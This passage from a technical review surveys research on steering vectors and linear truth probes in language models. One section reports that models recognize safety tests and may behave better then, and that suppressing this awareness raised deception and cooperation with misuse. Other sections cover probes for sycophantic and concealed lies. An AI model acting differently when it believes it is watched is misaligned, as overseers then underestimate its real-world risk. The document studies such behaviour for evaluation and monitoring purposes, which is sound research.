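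The full set of pairwise cosines would distinguish the noisy dataset from the other two, but their average would not. One cannot tell from geometry alone whether several directions represent one concept or several, because that depends on how finely one divides concepts.

Braun's results suggest that noise from fitting on too few examples does not explain most of the failures. In most of the datasets, a steering vector fitted on 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one fitted on 500. The 150 pairs were part of the 500, which raises the similarity slightly, but the vectors were clearly stable.

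The experiment is too narrow to support Braun's further claim that better training data cannot solve the problem. Braun bases this claim on the problem persisting across all seven prompt types, but the questions and their labels were the same in each. A label that covered four different behaviours would therefore have covered all four under every prompt type.

Braun also used logistic regression to find a direction along which the positive and negative activations barely overlapped, even in the least steerable datasets. But Braun fitted the direction on 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and measured the overlap on the same activations. With so many dimensions, some linear boundary will separate 1,000 points almost regardless of how they are labelled. A test on new activations would be needed to show that the direction captured the behaviour and that the difference of means had missed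 it.

Braun acknowledges that the link between geometry and steering success is only a correlation. A coherent linear representation of the behaviour might produce both high agreement and reliable steering. Testing this would require changing how a model represents a behaviour and measuring whether the model becomes easier to steer.

### From multiple choice to open-ended text

A question counts as anti-steerable even if steering moves m only slightly in the wrong direction. For example, a drop in m from 5 to 4.5 counts, although it only lowers the probability of the positive answer from 99.3% to 98.9%. The share of answers that steering reversed could therefore be much smaller than the 29% to 43% of questions that were anti-steerable.

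Multiple-choice tests also reduce behaviour to one decision at one token. Tan and colleagues considered open-ended text the most important setting, but found behaviour hard to measure objectively there. They relied on earlier findings that a model's tendencies in multiple-choice answers generally match those in its open-ended answers. Those findings make multiple choice a reasonable first test, but do not show that steering would fail on the same inputs in both settings.

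Part of the problem might disappear in open-ended text, where there are no A and B labels to bias the result, but other problems could appear. Developers usually steer at every token of a long answer, and the model continues from its own steered output, so small errors can build up and move the activations away from those in the calibration data. Strong steering can also make the text less fluent. Tests that use single questions cannot detect a direction that reverses during a conversation.

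Another limitation is that Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers now steer far more capable models. Tan and colleagues found that the behaviours had a similar order of steerability in Gemma-2-2b and the much larger Llama-3.1-70b, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to one model or size. But there is no good reason to expect the same percentages in current models, so anyone who relies on a steering vector today would have to measure its effect on individual inputs in the model they are using.

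### Steering models that recognize a test

One important use of steering is in safety tests before a model's release. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and they may behave better as a result. To estimate how they would behave otherwise, Anthropic has used steering to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses experiments of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

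Anthropic reported similar experiments in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report it published with the model in February 2026. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the experiments found modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other tests. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model might take part in misuse more often in real use than in tests.

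The card also gives an innocent explanation. Wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Suppressing that thought would then remove a defence, and the steered model would look more dangerous than the one people use. thezvi thought this explanation should not be hard to test.

Anthropic checked whether the steering reduced evaluation awareness itself. According to thezvi, steering made Opus 4.6 say less often that it was being tested, but had little effect on awareness that the model did not put into words. A drop in such mentions is therefore weak evidence that the vector worked, because the model may still recognize the test.

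Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It used the same three contrastive vectors as for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and deception rose more than it had in previous models. Using the same vectors makes the results easier to compare, but the vectors may not work equally well in each model. The larger rise could mean that Opus 4.7's honesty depends more on recognizing tests, or that the vectors suppressed its awareness of being tested more effectively.

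Checking the average effect on awareness would not be enough either, given how many questions the older vectors pushed backwards. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 more of every 100 tests if it did not recognize them as tests. If the vector suppresses awareness in 65 of the tests but strengthens it in the other 35, the developer will see only about 6.5 extra cases and underestimate the danger. Reporting the share of tests in which awareness rose would expose this problem. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the change in behaviour comes from simply disturbing the model.

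The need for reliable estimates has grown since then. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how large that influence was, or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

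## Twenty concepts tested for whether the direction turns from question to question

Braun's directional agreement does not distinguish noise, which averaging removes, from a direction that turns between inputs. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, separated them by giving models the same question under several different instructions. If the differences for one question agree with each other but not with those for other questions, the question itself must be changing the direction. ("Rank-1" steering means adding one fixed vector.)

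### Five pairs of instructions and a hundred questions

The researchers defined 20 concepts. Some were general ways of answering, such as hedging, moralizing and sycophancy. Others were narrow obsessions, such as the sea, cooking or the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-5 used each definition to write five pairs of opposed instructions and two sets of 100 questions, one for building the steering vector and one for testing it.

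Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B answered the first set of questions under every instruction. Robertson and colleagues subtracted the activation under the negative instruction from the one under the positive instruction, which gave 500 differences at each layer. They built the steering vector from activations averaged over the whole response, because that version steered better. To measure agreement, they used the activation at the last token of the prompt.

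Unlike the multiple-choice studies, this test had the models write open-ended answers of up to 256 tokens, with the vector added at each token. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on both how strongly it expressed the concept and how coherent it was. The steering score is the average of the two. A coherent answer with no trace of the concept therefore scores about 50, so most of the useful range lies above that. Two other judge models gave lower concept scores on average but ranked the settings similarly.

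### Concept granularity

Robertson and colleagues compare two average cosines at each layer:

γ = average cosine between differences that share a question

A = average cosine between all differences

G = γ / A

They call G concept granularity and average it over the layers. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 pairs of differences share a question, so A almost entirely measures agreement between questions.

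Suppose γ is 0.6 and A is 0.3, so that G is 2. Independent noise in each difference would lower both cosines by the same factor and leave G at 1, so noise can't explain the gap. Dividing A by γ removes the effect of noise and gives a cosine of 0.5, so without noise the directions for two typical questions would be 60 degrees apart.

G would therefore be 1 for the previous section's imaginary dataset with one direction plus noise, and 4 for the one with two directions 120 degrees apart. It would also be 4 for the one with four behaviours under one label, if each question always brought out the same one of the four. So a high G can't show whether one concept's direction turns or several concepts share a name.

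Across the 20 concepts and three models, G ranged from 0.73 to 1.30, so no real concept came close to 2. By the same calculation, 1.30 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees. Steering could still fail on a minority of inputs, even though that angle seems harmless, because G is an average. If 92% of questions shared one direction and the other 8% had a direction 120 degrees away, G would be only about 1.28, but the average vector would steer all of that 8% backwards.

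In 21 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, G was below 1, so differences from the same question agreed less than differences from different questions. The wording of the instructions probably caused this. Two differences from the same question always come from different instruction pairs, but two differences from different questions come from the same instruction pair a fifth of the time. Strong effects of wording therefore raise A but not γ.

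A low G can therefore mean that the instructions disagree, rather than that the direction is stable. Hallucination had the lowest G on Gemma 3 27B, at 0.73. Robertson and colleagues found that two of its five instruction pairs pointed away from the rest on that model. A cleaner measure would divide γ by the average cosine between differences that share neither a question nor an instruction pair.

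### Content that answers to one question share

A question can also raise γ without turning the concept direction. For example, when the concept is maritime and the question is about mortgages, the model may be about to compare a loan to a voyage under all five positive instructions and to explain interest rates under all five negative ones. Subtraction removes what the two states share, but the comparison to a voyage is only in the positive state, so it remains in all five differences for that question. It does not appear in any of the differences for a question about gardening.

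Suppose every difference is the sum of three parts at right angles to each other: a concept direction of length 1 that never changes, content of length 1 specific to the question, and noise of length 1.15. Two differences for the same question share the first two parts, so their cosine is 2/3.33 = 0.6. Differences for separate questions share only the concept direction, so their cosine is 1/3.33 = 0.3. These are the same values that gave G = 2 above, but here the concept has a global direction, which averaging over 100 questions would recover almost perfectly.

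Robertson and colleagues analysed the scatter using activations averaged over the responses. They attributed 42% of it to the question, 16% to the instruction pair and 42% to the particular combination of the two. The question's share is partly an artefact of the number of questions. With 100 questions and five instruction pairs, about 20% of the scatter would be attributed to questions even if it were all noise. Subtracting the part expected from noise leaves about 30%, which is still substantial. Concepts with a large question effect in one model also tended to have one in the others (rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87). However, the calculation can't show whether the effect comes from a turning concept or from shared content.

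For eight concepts, the researchers also steered along the axis on which the questions differed most. The average score fell by 18.8 points, and the vector seemed unable to produce the concept. Shared content would explain this result, because the axis would then have nothing to do with the concept. Rotation could also explain it, since a vector that promotes the concept on some questions and suppresses it on others may have no effect on average. A more decisive test would steer each question with the average of its own five differences, then use the same vector on other questions. If the direction turns, the vector should produce the concept well on its own question and poorly on the others. If the extra part is only content, the vector should produce the concept on the other questions too, along with unrelated remarks about the original question's topic, such as mortgages.

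### How much granularity predicts

Concepts with higher granularity had lower best steering scores, with a correlation of −0.46. This correlation is labeled Pearson in the abstract but Spearman (rank) in the main text and in the appendix, where it covers all 60 combinations of model and concept. Its square is 0.21, so granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking. The correlation with search cost is 0.44 in the abstract (Pearson) and 0.37 in the main text (Spearman), which corresponds to 19% or 14% of the variation.

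The 60 combinations also cover only 20 concepts, each tested in three models. Within each model, the published scores give rank correlations of −0.38 for Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 for Llama and −0.51 for Gemma 2 2B. It is encouraging that all three are negative, but a correlation as strong as −0.38 among 20 concepts would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Some low scores have little to do with geometry. Apathy and self-deprecation scored lowest on Gemma 3 27B, although their granularity was unremarkable. They also scored lowest when the researchers simply instructed the model to behave that way. This was mainly because the judge gave the answers low marks for coherence, as it is hard to tell an apathetic answer from a bad one.

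### Finding the layer and strength

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single vector usually exists, and that the main difficulty is finding the layer and strength at which it works. Many evaluations use the same layer or few layers for every concept, so a poor score may only mean that nobody tried the right setting.

Their results on Gemma 3 27B strongly support this. The table compares the best single vector with the five positive instructions for a selection of concepts.

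| Concept | Granularity | Best vector | Average instruction | Best instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating | 0.73 | 91.3 | 89.6 | 92.1 |
| Apathetic | 0.82 | 74.2 | 63.7 | 76.4 |
| Sycophantic | 0.97 | 84.8 | 77.6 | 83.9 |
| Evil | 1.02 | 79.8 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.06 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 90.2 |
| Numerical | 1.15 | 87.8 | 83.1 | 87.5 |
| References to media | 1.18 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 91.5 |

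The best vector beat the average instruction on 10 of the 20 concepts and came within two points on eight more. It beat the average instruction on seven of the ten concepts with G below 1 but only three of the ten with G above 1, as the theory would predict. This comparison is biased toward steering because the search chose the best setting using the same 100 questions used to score it. Steering beat the best of the five instructions, which had the same advantage, on three concepts.

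The claim is weaker for the other models. The best vector for "evil" scored 59.9 on Llama and 55.3 on Gemma 2 2B, not far above the 50 that a coherent answer with no evil in it would score. A high average also doesn't show how many questions a vector pushed the wrong way, which was the problem Tan and colleagues had found.

To shorten the search for a good combination of layer and strength, Robertson and colleagues used A to choose which layers to try. An optimizer had 50 trials and used earlier results to choose each new one. With every layer available, it took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of the best score. Restricted to the 15 layers with the highest A, it took 8.2, a reduction of 39.8%. The final score hardly changed on average, though it fell noticeably in 8 of the 60 cases, by as much as 10.8 points.

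On Gemma 3 27B, steering worked best between layers 28 and 34, near the middle of the network, for 16 of the 20 concepts. The best layer varied more on Llama, from layer 5 for a professional tone to layer 45 for talk of charts and graphs. A badly chosen layer could therefore explain some published failures, though probably not those Tan and colleagues reported, because they had checked for it.

Robertson and colleagues combined their measurements into a procedure called GRACE, which looks for repairable faults before anyone steers the model:

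- If a few differences are far longer than the rest, GRACE rescales all of them to the same length before averaging. This raised the Golden Gate Bridge score on Gemma 3 27B by 6.5 points.
- If some instruction pairs disagree with the majority, it can drop them. This gained 3.2 points for hallucination on Gemma 2 2B but lowered the score on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers recommend a small trial first.
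- If the prompt and response activations suggest different layers, it searches the best layers from both lists. The two disagreed badly in 21 of the 60 cases, which is also a reason for caution about G, since the researchers measured it on prompt activations but steered with response activations.

They report that these repairs mostly help concepts with low granularity. But the largest gain was for the Golden Gate Bridge, which had the sixth-highest granularity of the 20 concepts on that model. Evidently, a concept can have both high granularity and a badly estimated vector.

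### Hundreds of concepts steered with single vectors

"Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models" (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Boix-Adserà, *Science*, February 2026) provides the strongest evidence that single directions work broadly. It extends the methods of their earlier *Aggregate and conquer*. The researchers steered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, places and personas. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. The method also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi, and newer and larger models were easier to steer.

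MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes how to build a "conspiracy theorist" vector, starting from 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. A model steered with this vector explained the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would.

The researchers find each concept vector with the method Beaglehole and colleagues describe in the earlier paper, rather than with a difference of means. They train a nonlinear predictor to recognize the concept from activations. At each training example, they compute the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the prediction most. They average the matrices ggᵀ over the examples, refit the predictor so that it gives more weight to the directions that most affected its predictions, and repeat. The main axis of the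 final matrix is the concept vector for that layer. Although the predictor is nonlinear, steering adds the same vector at a given layer for every input.

This method steered some concepts on which older contrastive methods failed, so some directions that seemed to be missing had just been estimated badly. But it isn't designed to detect reversals. The gradients g and −g give the same matrix, so an axis along which the concept rises in one region and falls in another would look as important as one with a constant meaning. Success with 512 concepts makes frequent reversals unlikely for moods and personas, but doesn't rule them out for a minority of inputs. The team's next step is to adapt the steering to specific inputs.

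In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the main ways of controlling a model on one benchmark and got a less favourable result for steering. Prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, so there was often a good direction for reading a concept even where steering performed worse.

Prompting has an advantage over any fixed steering vector because the model can combine an instruction with the question, so its activations can change differently for each input. Robertson and colleagues' 500 differences measure that change, and a steering vector replaces them with their average. Their results on Gemma 3 27B suggest that, after a careful search, the average is often good enough. They count AxBench among the evaluations that fixed a few layers in advance, so some of the gap between prompting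 and steering that Wu and colleagues found could be due to the settings.

### Alignment with the model's output

Steering might also be uneven because some directions have no clear path to the output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tests this with the logit lens, a method that takes the matrix a model uses to turn its final activation into logits and applies it to an earlier layer. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which this already gives the correct next token. Billa also trains a small nonlinear network to recover the answer from the same activations, which leads to three predictions:

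- If even the nonlinear network fails, the layer does not yet contain the concept and no steering method will work there.
- If the network succeeds but the logit lens fails, the information is present in a form that a difference of means can't use.
- If the logit lens succeeds, a difference of means should steer well.

Billa tested 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as continents or odd and even numbers. Across five models, the rank correlation between a concept's highest linear accessibility and its largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. In one demonstration on Gemma 2 2B, adding a vector at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while steering at the middle layer had no effect.

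A trained linear probe classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. High probe accuracy at a layer therefore does not show that steering will work there, even if the concept's direction stays the same from input to input.

These correlations are far higher than the 0.46 for granularity, but the task is much easier. Every answer is a single token, and steering succeeds if it raises that token's probability. Near the end of the network, a vector that points towards the output direction for "Paris" will raise the probability of "Paris" almost by definition. Many of the concepts also had an accessibility near zero and no steering effect, which strengthens the correlation. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though it stayed at 0.84 or above on Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. When Billa compared concepts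 whose prompts had different formats, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

Two exceptions show factors that accessibility does not measure. One odd-or-even task had an accessibility of 0.27, but steering barely changed the answer because the vector did not point towards the token "odd". A gender task had an accessibility of 0.50, but "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left less room for an increase.

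Linear accessibility does not seem to explain how well broad behaviours can be steered. Billa found that linear accessibility stayed at zero through roughly the first three quarters of the network and then rose sharply, but most of the concepts Robertson and colleagues tested on Gemma 3 27B steered best near the middle layers. Behaviours such as hedging have no single correct token, so later layers have to turn the steered state into suitable words for each answer.

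*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides more direct evidence against the logit lens as a general test. Nadaf studied function vectors, which are differences of means taken from prompts with worked examples of a task, in 4,032 transfers between prompt templates, covering 12 tasks and six models. Some vectors steered the model even though the logit lens could not recover the answer, contrary to the expectation that steering would fail in such cases. Low accessibility is therefore a warning sign for simple factual answers, but it doesn't prove that a concept can't be steered.

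### Fixed directions that overlap

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains uneven steering while still assuming that each concept has a fixed direction. It drops the assumption that the directions of unrelated concepts are at right angles. A space with d dimensions can have only d directions at right angles to one another, and a model has to represent many more concepts than that. Some directions must therefore overlap, so moving the activation along one also moves it along others.

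Overlap makes the cause of a difference ambiguous. Imagine a plane with three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

A change of (1, 0) could be a full step towards the first concept or a step away from both of the others, since −a₂ − a₃ is also (1, 0). Two inputs can therefore have the same difference vector even when different mixtures of concepts produced it.

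The cylinder describes the surroundings of one input. Its axis runs from the input's current activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector fitted on other examples rarely points exactly along this axis, so it usually has a sideways part, perpendicular to the axis. Gao and colleagues summarize the sideways part in a plane divided into sectors. In the sensitive sectors, it helps the target concept appear. In the others, competing concepts delay or suppress the target concept. The size of the sideways part can be calculated from the axis and the steering vector, but their theory implies that the locations of the sensitive sectors can't be.

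They tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in two older models, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. When they removed more of the sideways part, the text stayed coherent at higher steering strengths, but the concept also needed a higher strength to appear. They then compared pairs of inputs under the same steering vector. The similarity between two inputs' difference vectors had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the similarity between the strengths at which the concept first appeared.

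This null result challenges any attempt to predict individual outcomes from the angles between differences, including attempts based on granularity. It is weaker evidence for the cylinder itself. The difference from a single pair of prompts and the strength at which a judge first notices a concept are both noisy, and that noise would produce a correlation near zero under almost any theory.

The maps of individual cylinders also need careful reading, because the method made a dominant axis likely from the start. The researchers optimized a set of vectors for one input, starting each from a multiple of that input's difference vector, and took the main axis of the results as the cylinder's axis. The good and bad sectors stayed in nearly the same places as the steering strength increased, which is a more informative finding.

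If the hypothesis is right, steering along a global direction may not have the same effect on every input. Refitting the vector on better data would not remove this variation, which comes from what else is active in each input. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, therefore treats aggregate trends as reliable and outcomes for single inputs as unpredictable. A developer could steer along an input's own axis, but finding that axis requires a version of the prompt that already asks for the concept.

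### Vectors that change behaviour without matching the concept

All these explanations assume that a vector which produces a concept points along the model's representation of it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested this for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B by breaking steering vectors from four methods into sparse autoencoder features and checking whether the intended concept's feature was among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance for any method at any of the five layers tested. Vectors trained directly to change the output changed behaviour most, but they were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

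Shukla's result shows that two popular ways of locating a concept disagree, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. The features may be partly at fault, because tests by Korznikov and colleagues on partly random autoencoders suggest that a feature labelled "deception" may not be the model's own representation of deception.

Experiments that do not rely on autoencoders support the same conclusion. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and reports that very different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour. Adding a component at right angles to a working vector often made no detectable difference. If that component is as long as the original vector, the new vector points 45 degrees away and still steers equally well. This is more than the 40 degrees implied by the highest granularity that Robertson and colleagues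 found. An angle of 45 degrees between the vectors for two questions therefore need not mean that the concept has turned in a way that affects the model's behaviour.

Even when a concept has one consistent reading direction, steering along it can have the opposite of the intended effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that adding a vector along which positive examples score higher can systematically suppress the concept. A developer who sees a vector's steering effect reverse on new inputs therefore has to test reading and steering separately. If a probe along the same vector still ranks those inputs correctly, it may still work as a monitor.

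## Whether truth has one direction or a different one for each task

A truth probe that worked on any input could flag false statements that nobody was able to check. Such a probe is possible only if truth has a global direction. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether it does, although their measurements conflict much less. In 2025 a team at Apple concluded that each task has its own direction. In 2026 a team based mainly at Columbia University concluded that general and specific directions exist side by side.

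### Seven tasks with little in common

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. Their seven datasets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematical word problems. In the main experiment, the probes read the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B at the token that ends the answer.

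Each probe worked well on its own dataset. The probes for three general-knowledge datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) also worked on one another's questions, but most other transfers failed. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When the researchers fitted sparse probes, which use only some of the neurons, most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of those neurons.

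These cosines are too large for the directions to be called orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.02. The sparse probes are also weak evidence, because when two neurons carry nearly the same information, a sparse fit tends to keep one and drop the other, and small differences between datasets can determine which.

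Azizian and colleagues ran a more convincing test that needed no geometry. They trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever task they left out. A more complex classifier, which routed each input to one of 16 small neural networks, did no better. They then used labelled examples from the seventh task to fit a weighted sum of the other six probes. This still performed worse than a probe trained on the seventh task without that restriction, so no weighted sum of the other six directions could fully reproduce the seventh task's direction.

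Yet a single probe trained on all seven tasks together was only slightly worse than seven separate probes.

### Correctness directions from fifty examples

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found even smaller cosines. They studied five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology part of MMLU (a large collection of exam questions) and TruthfulQA. They computed a direction for each benchmark by averaging the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers to about fifty questions. Most of the cosines between these directions were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31.

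They then used the ARC direction to choose answers on other benchmarks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the model's most probable answer.

| Test | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
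| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The TruthfulQA rows support the view that truth has a different direction for each task, since a direction fitted to that benchmark helped far more than the one from ARC. HellaSwag is less relevant because its "correct" answers are the most natural ways to finish a passage, which aren't true in the way that scientific facts are.

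The biology row shows that a direction can transfer to another task even when its cosine with that task's own direction is low. In Qwen 1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 points, while biology's own direction did not raise it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this failure to the calibration data, because MMLU supplies only 10 to 30 calibration examples per subject. The noise from so few examples would also lower the cosine.

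The ARC direction did not help with answers that a model had written freely. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's most likely answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. They suggest that long answers end in a different region of activation space from the short ones in the calibration data, but they did not test whether calibrating on long answers solves the problem.

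### Five types of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Azizian and colleagues probed whether a model's own answer was right, and a model can be wrong without any internal sign of it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) instead mostly probed true and false statements that they had presented as the model's own words.

The statements covered five types of truth:

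- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, meaning whether an action is acceptable.

Probes on a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between all five types of statement. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. One language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the statements for four of the types, so the probes might have relied on some quirk of its false statements. But the ethical items came from an older dataset with a different format, which makes that explanation less likely.

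The probes transferred to some existing tests of dishonesty, such as one in which a model conceals insider trading, but they failed on two new datasets. One contained sycophantic lies. The model answered a science question, then answered it again after a user claiming to be an expert suggested a different answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. In the honest examples, the user suggested the answer the model had already given.

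Probes trained on the five types had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies. But some of the "lies" may have been sincere, because a model can treat an expert's opinion as evidence. The model switched answers more often when it was less confident in its first one, which is consistent with this explanation. The researchers tried to limit the problem by keeping only first answers that were confident or correct.

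In the other new dataset, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and labelled true statements as lies, because such statements broke the user's expectation. A perfect detector of literal falsehood would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, and a perfect detector of unexpected answers would have an AUROC of 1. The existing probes again scored close to chance, so they tracked neither property cleanly. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, which is equivalent to 0.72 with the labels reversed.

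Some of the separation between sycophantic and other lies seems to arise in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the five types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In the Qwen models, the corresponding change in the directions appeared only when the researchers fitted the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but did not test whether it causes the sycophancy.

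### What a jointly trained probe has learned

A probe trained on all ten of the study's datasets did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain often fails to find it. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar improvement on five question-answering datasets. Probes trained on one dataset had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the others, but joint training raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in chat models with at least a billion parameters.

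A probe trained jointly on several domains can succeed even when the domains share no truth direction. Suppose that three domains encode truth along three different coordinates, and that the other two coordinates are constant within each domain. A probe trained on the first two domains has weights (1, 1, 0). It separates true from false statements perfectly in both, but gives true and false statements in the third domain the same score. Adding the third domain to the training data changes the weights to (1, 1, 1), and the probe then works in all three.

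This could explain why the joint probe of Azizian and colleagues performed about as well as the sum of the separately trained probes, as it would in the three-domain example. The result only makes it unlikely that the directions strongly oppose each other. Azizian and colleagues take it as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, but directions that point roughly the same way can also be added without harm.

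The same explanation can't account for transfer between the five types of truth, because each of those probes was trained on only one type. The evidence for a shared direction is therefore strong across different types of simple statements, but much weaker across statements, sycophancy and inverted expectations together.

### Why a cosine near zero can mislead

In the study by Ying and colleagues, most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine similarity near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Cosine similarity weights every dimension equally, but activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. In the study's data, most of the variation lay in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, so the training data barely constrain them, and two probes can differ greatly there by chance.

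The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by giving more weight to directions along which the data vary:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. With this choice of Σ, the result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data.

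Take activations with two uncorrelated entries, whose variances are 100 and 1, and two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary cosine is 0, so the probes look unrelated. But the first entry typically varies by about 10 and the second by only about 1, so both scores depend almost entirely on the first entry. The Mahalanobis cosine is

(100 − 1) / √(101 × 101) ≈ 0.98

and the probes rank nearly all inputs in the same order.

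The correlation depends on the data as well as the probes. If the second entry also had a variance of 100 in some other region, the correlation there would be 0. Two probes can therefore be interchangeable on the calibration data but have uncorrelated outputs after a distribution shift. A high correlation also doesn't mean that two directions will have the same effect when used for steering. Adding (1, 1) to an activation raises the second entry, while adding (1, −1) lowers it, and later layers may be sensitive to that entry even though it normally varies little.

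### Measuring transfer and forecasting it

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted AUROC after transfer with an R² of 0.98, meaning a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation. The R² for the ordinary cosine was 0.56. Ying and colleagues used the covariance of the test data and compared each probe with a second probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain. Anyone who has those labels can measure the AUROC directly, so this isn't a way to find out in advance whether a probe will work on new inputs.

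A follow-up paper explains why the fit is so close. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, let s be the discriminability index d′ from the steering studies, applied to true and false examples and given a minus sign when the probe ranks the false ones higher. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, then

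AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If the test domain's own probe separates the groups almost perfectly, then

Mahalanobis cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

Both curves flatten at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
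| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The second formula is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the true/false labels. If a probe separates true from false examples in the test domain almost perfectly, its scores nearly match the labels, so comparing another probe with it is nearly the same as comparing that probe with the labels. The R² of 0.98 therefore mainly shows that two ways of grading a probe on the same labelled domain agree.

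The relationship held with an R² of at least 0.93 across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, including gender classification and general language tasks. It was weaker (R² of 0.79) when the test domain's direction was a difference of means. The researchers suggest that methods that find a truth direction without labels could provide the comparison probe and so make real forecasts possible, but they haven't tested this.

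A developer could compute the correlation between two existing probes on new, unlabeled inputs. If the probes agreed on the calibration data but disagree on the new inputs, at least one has become less accurate. Continued agreement would be less informative, since both could fail in the same way.

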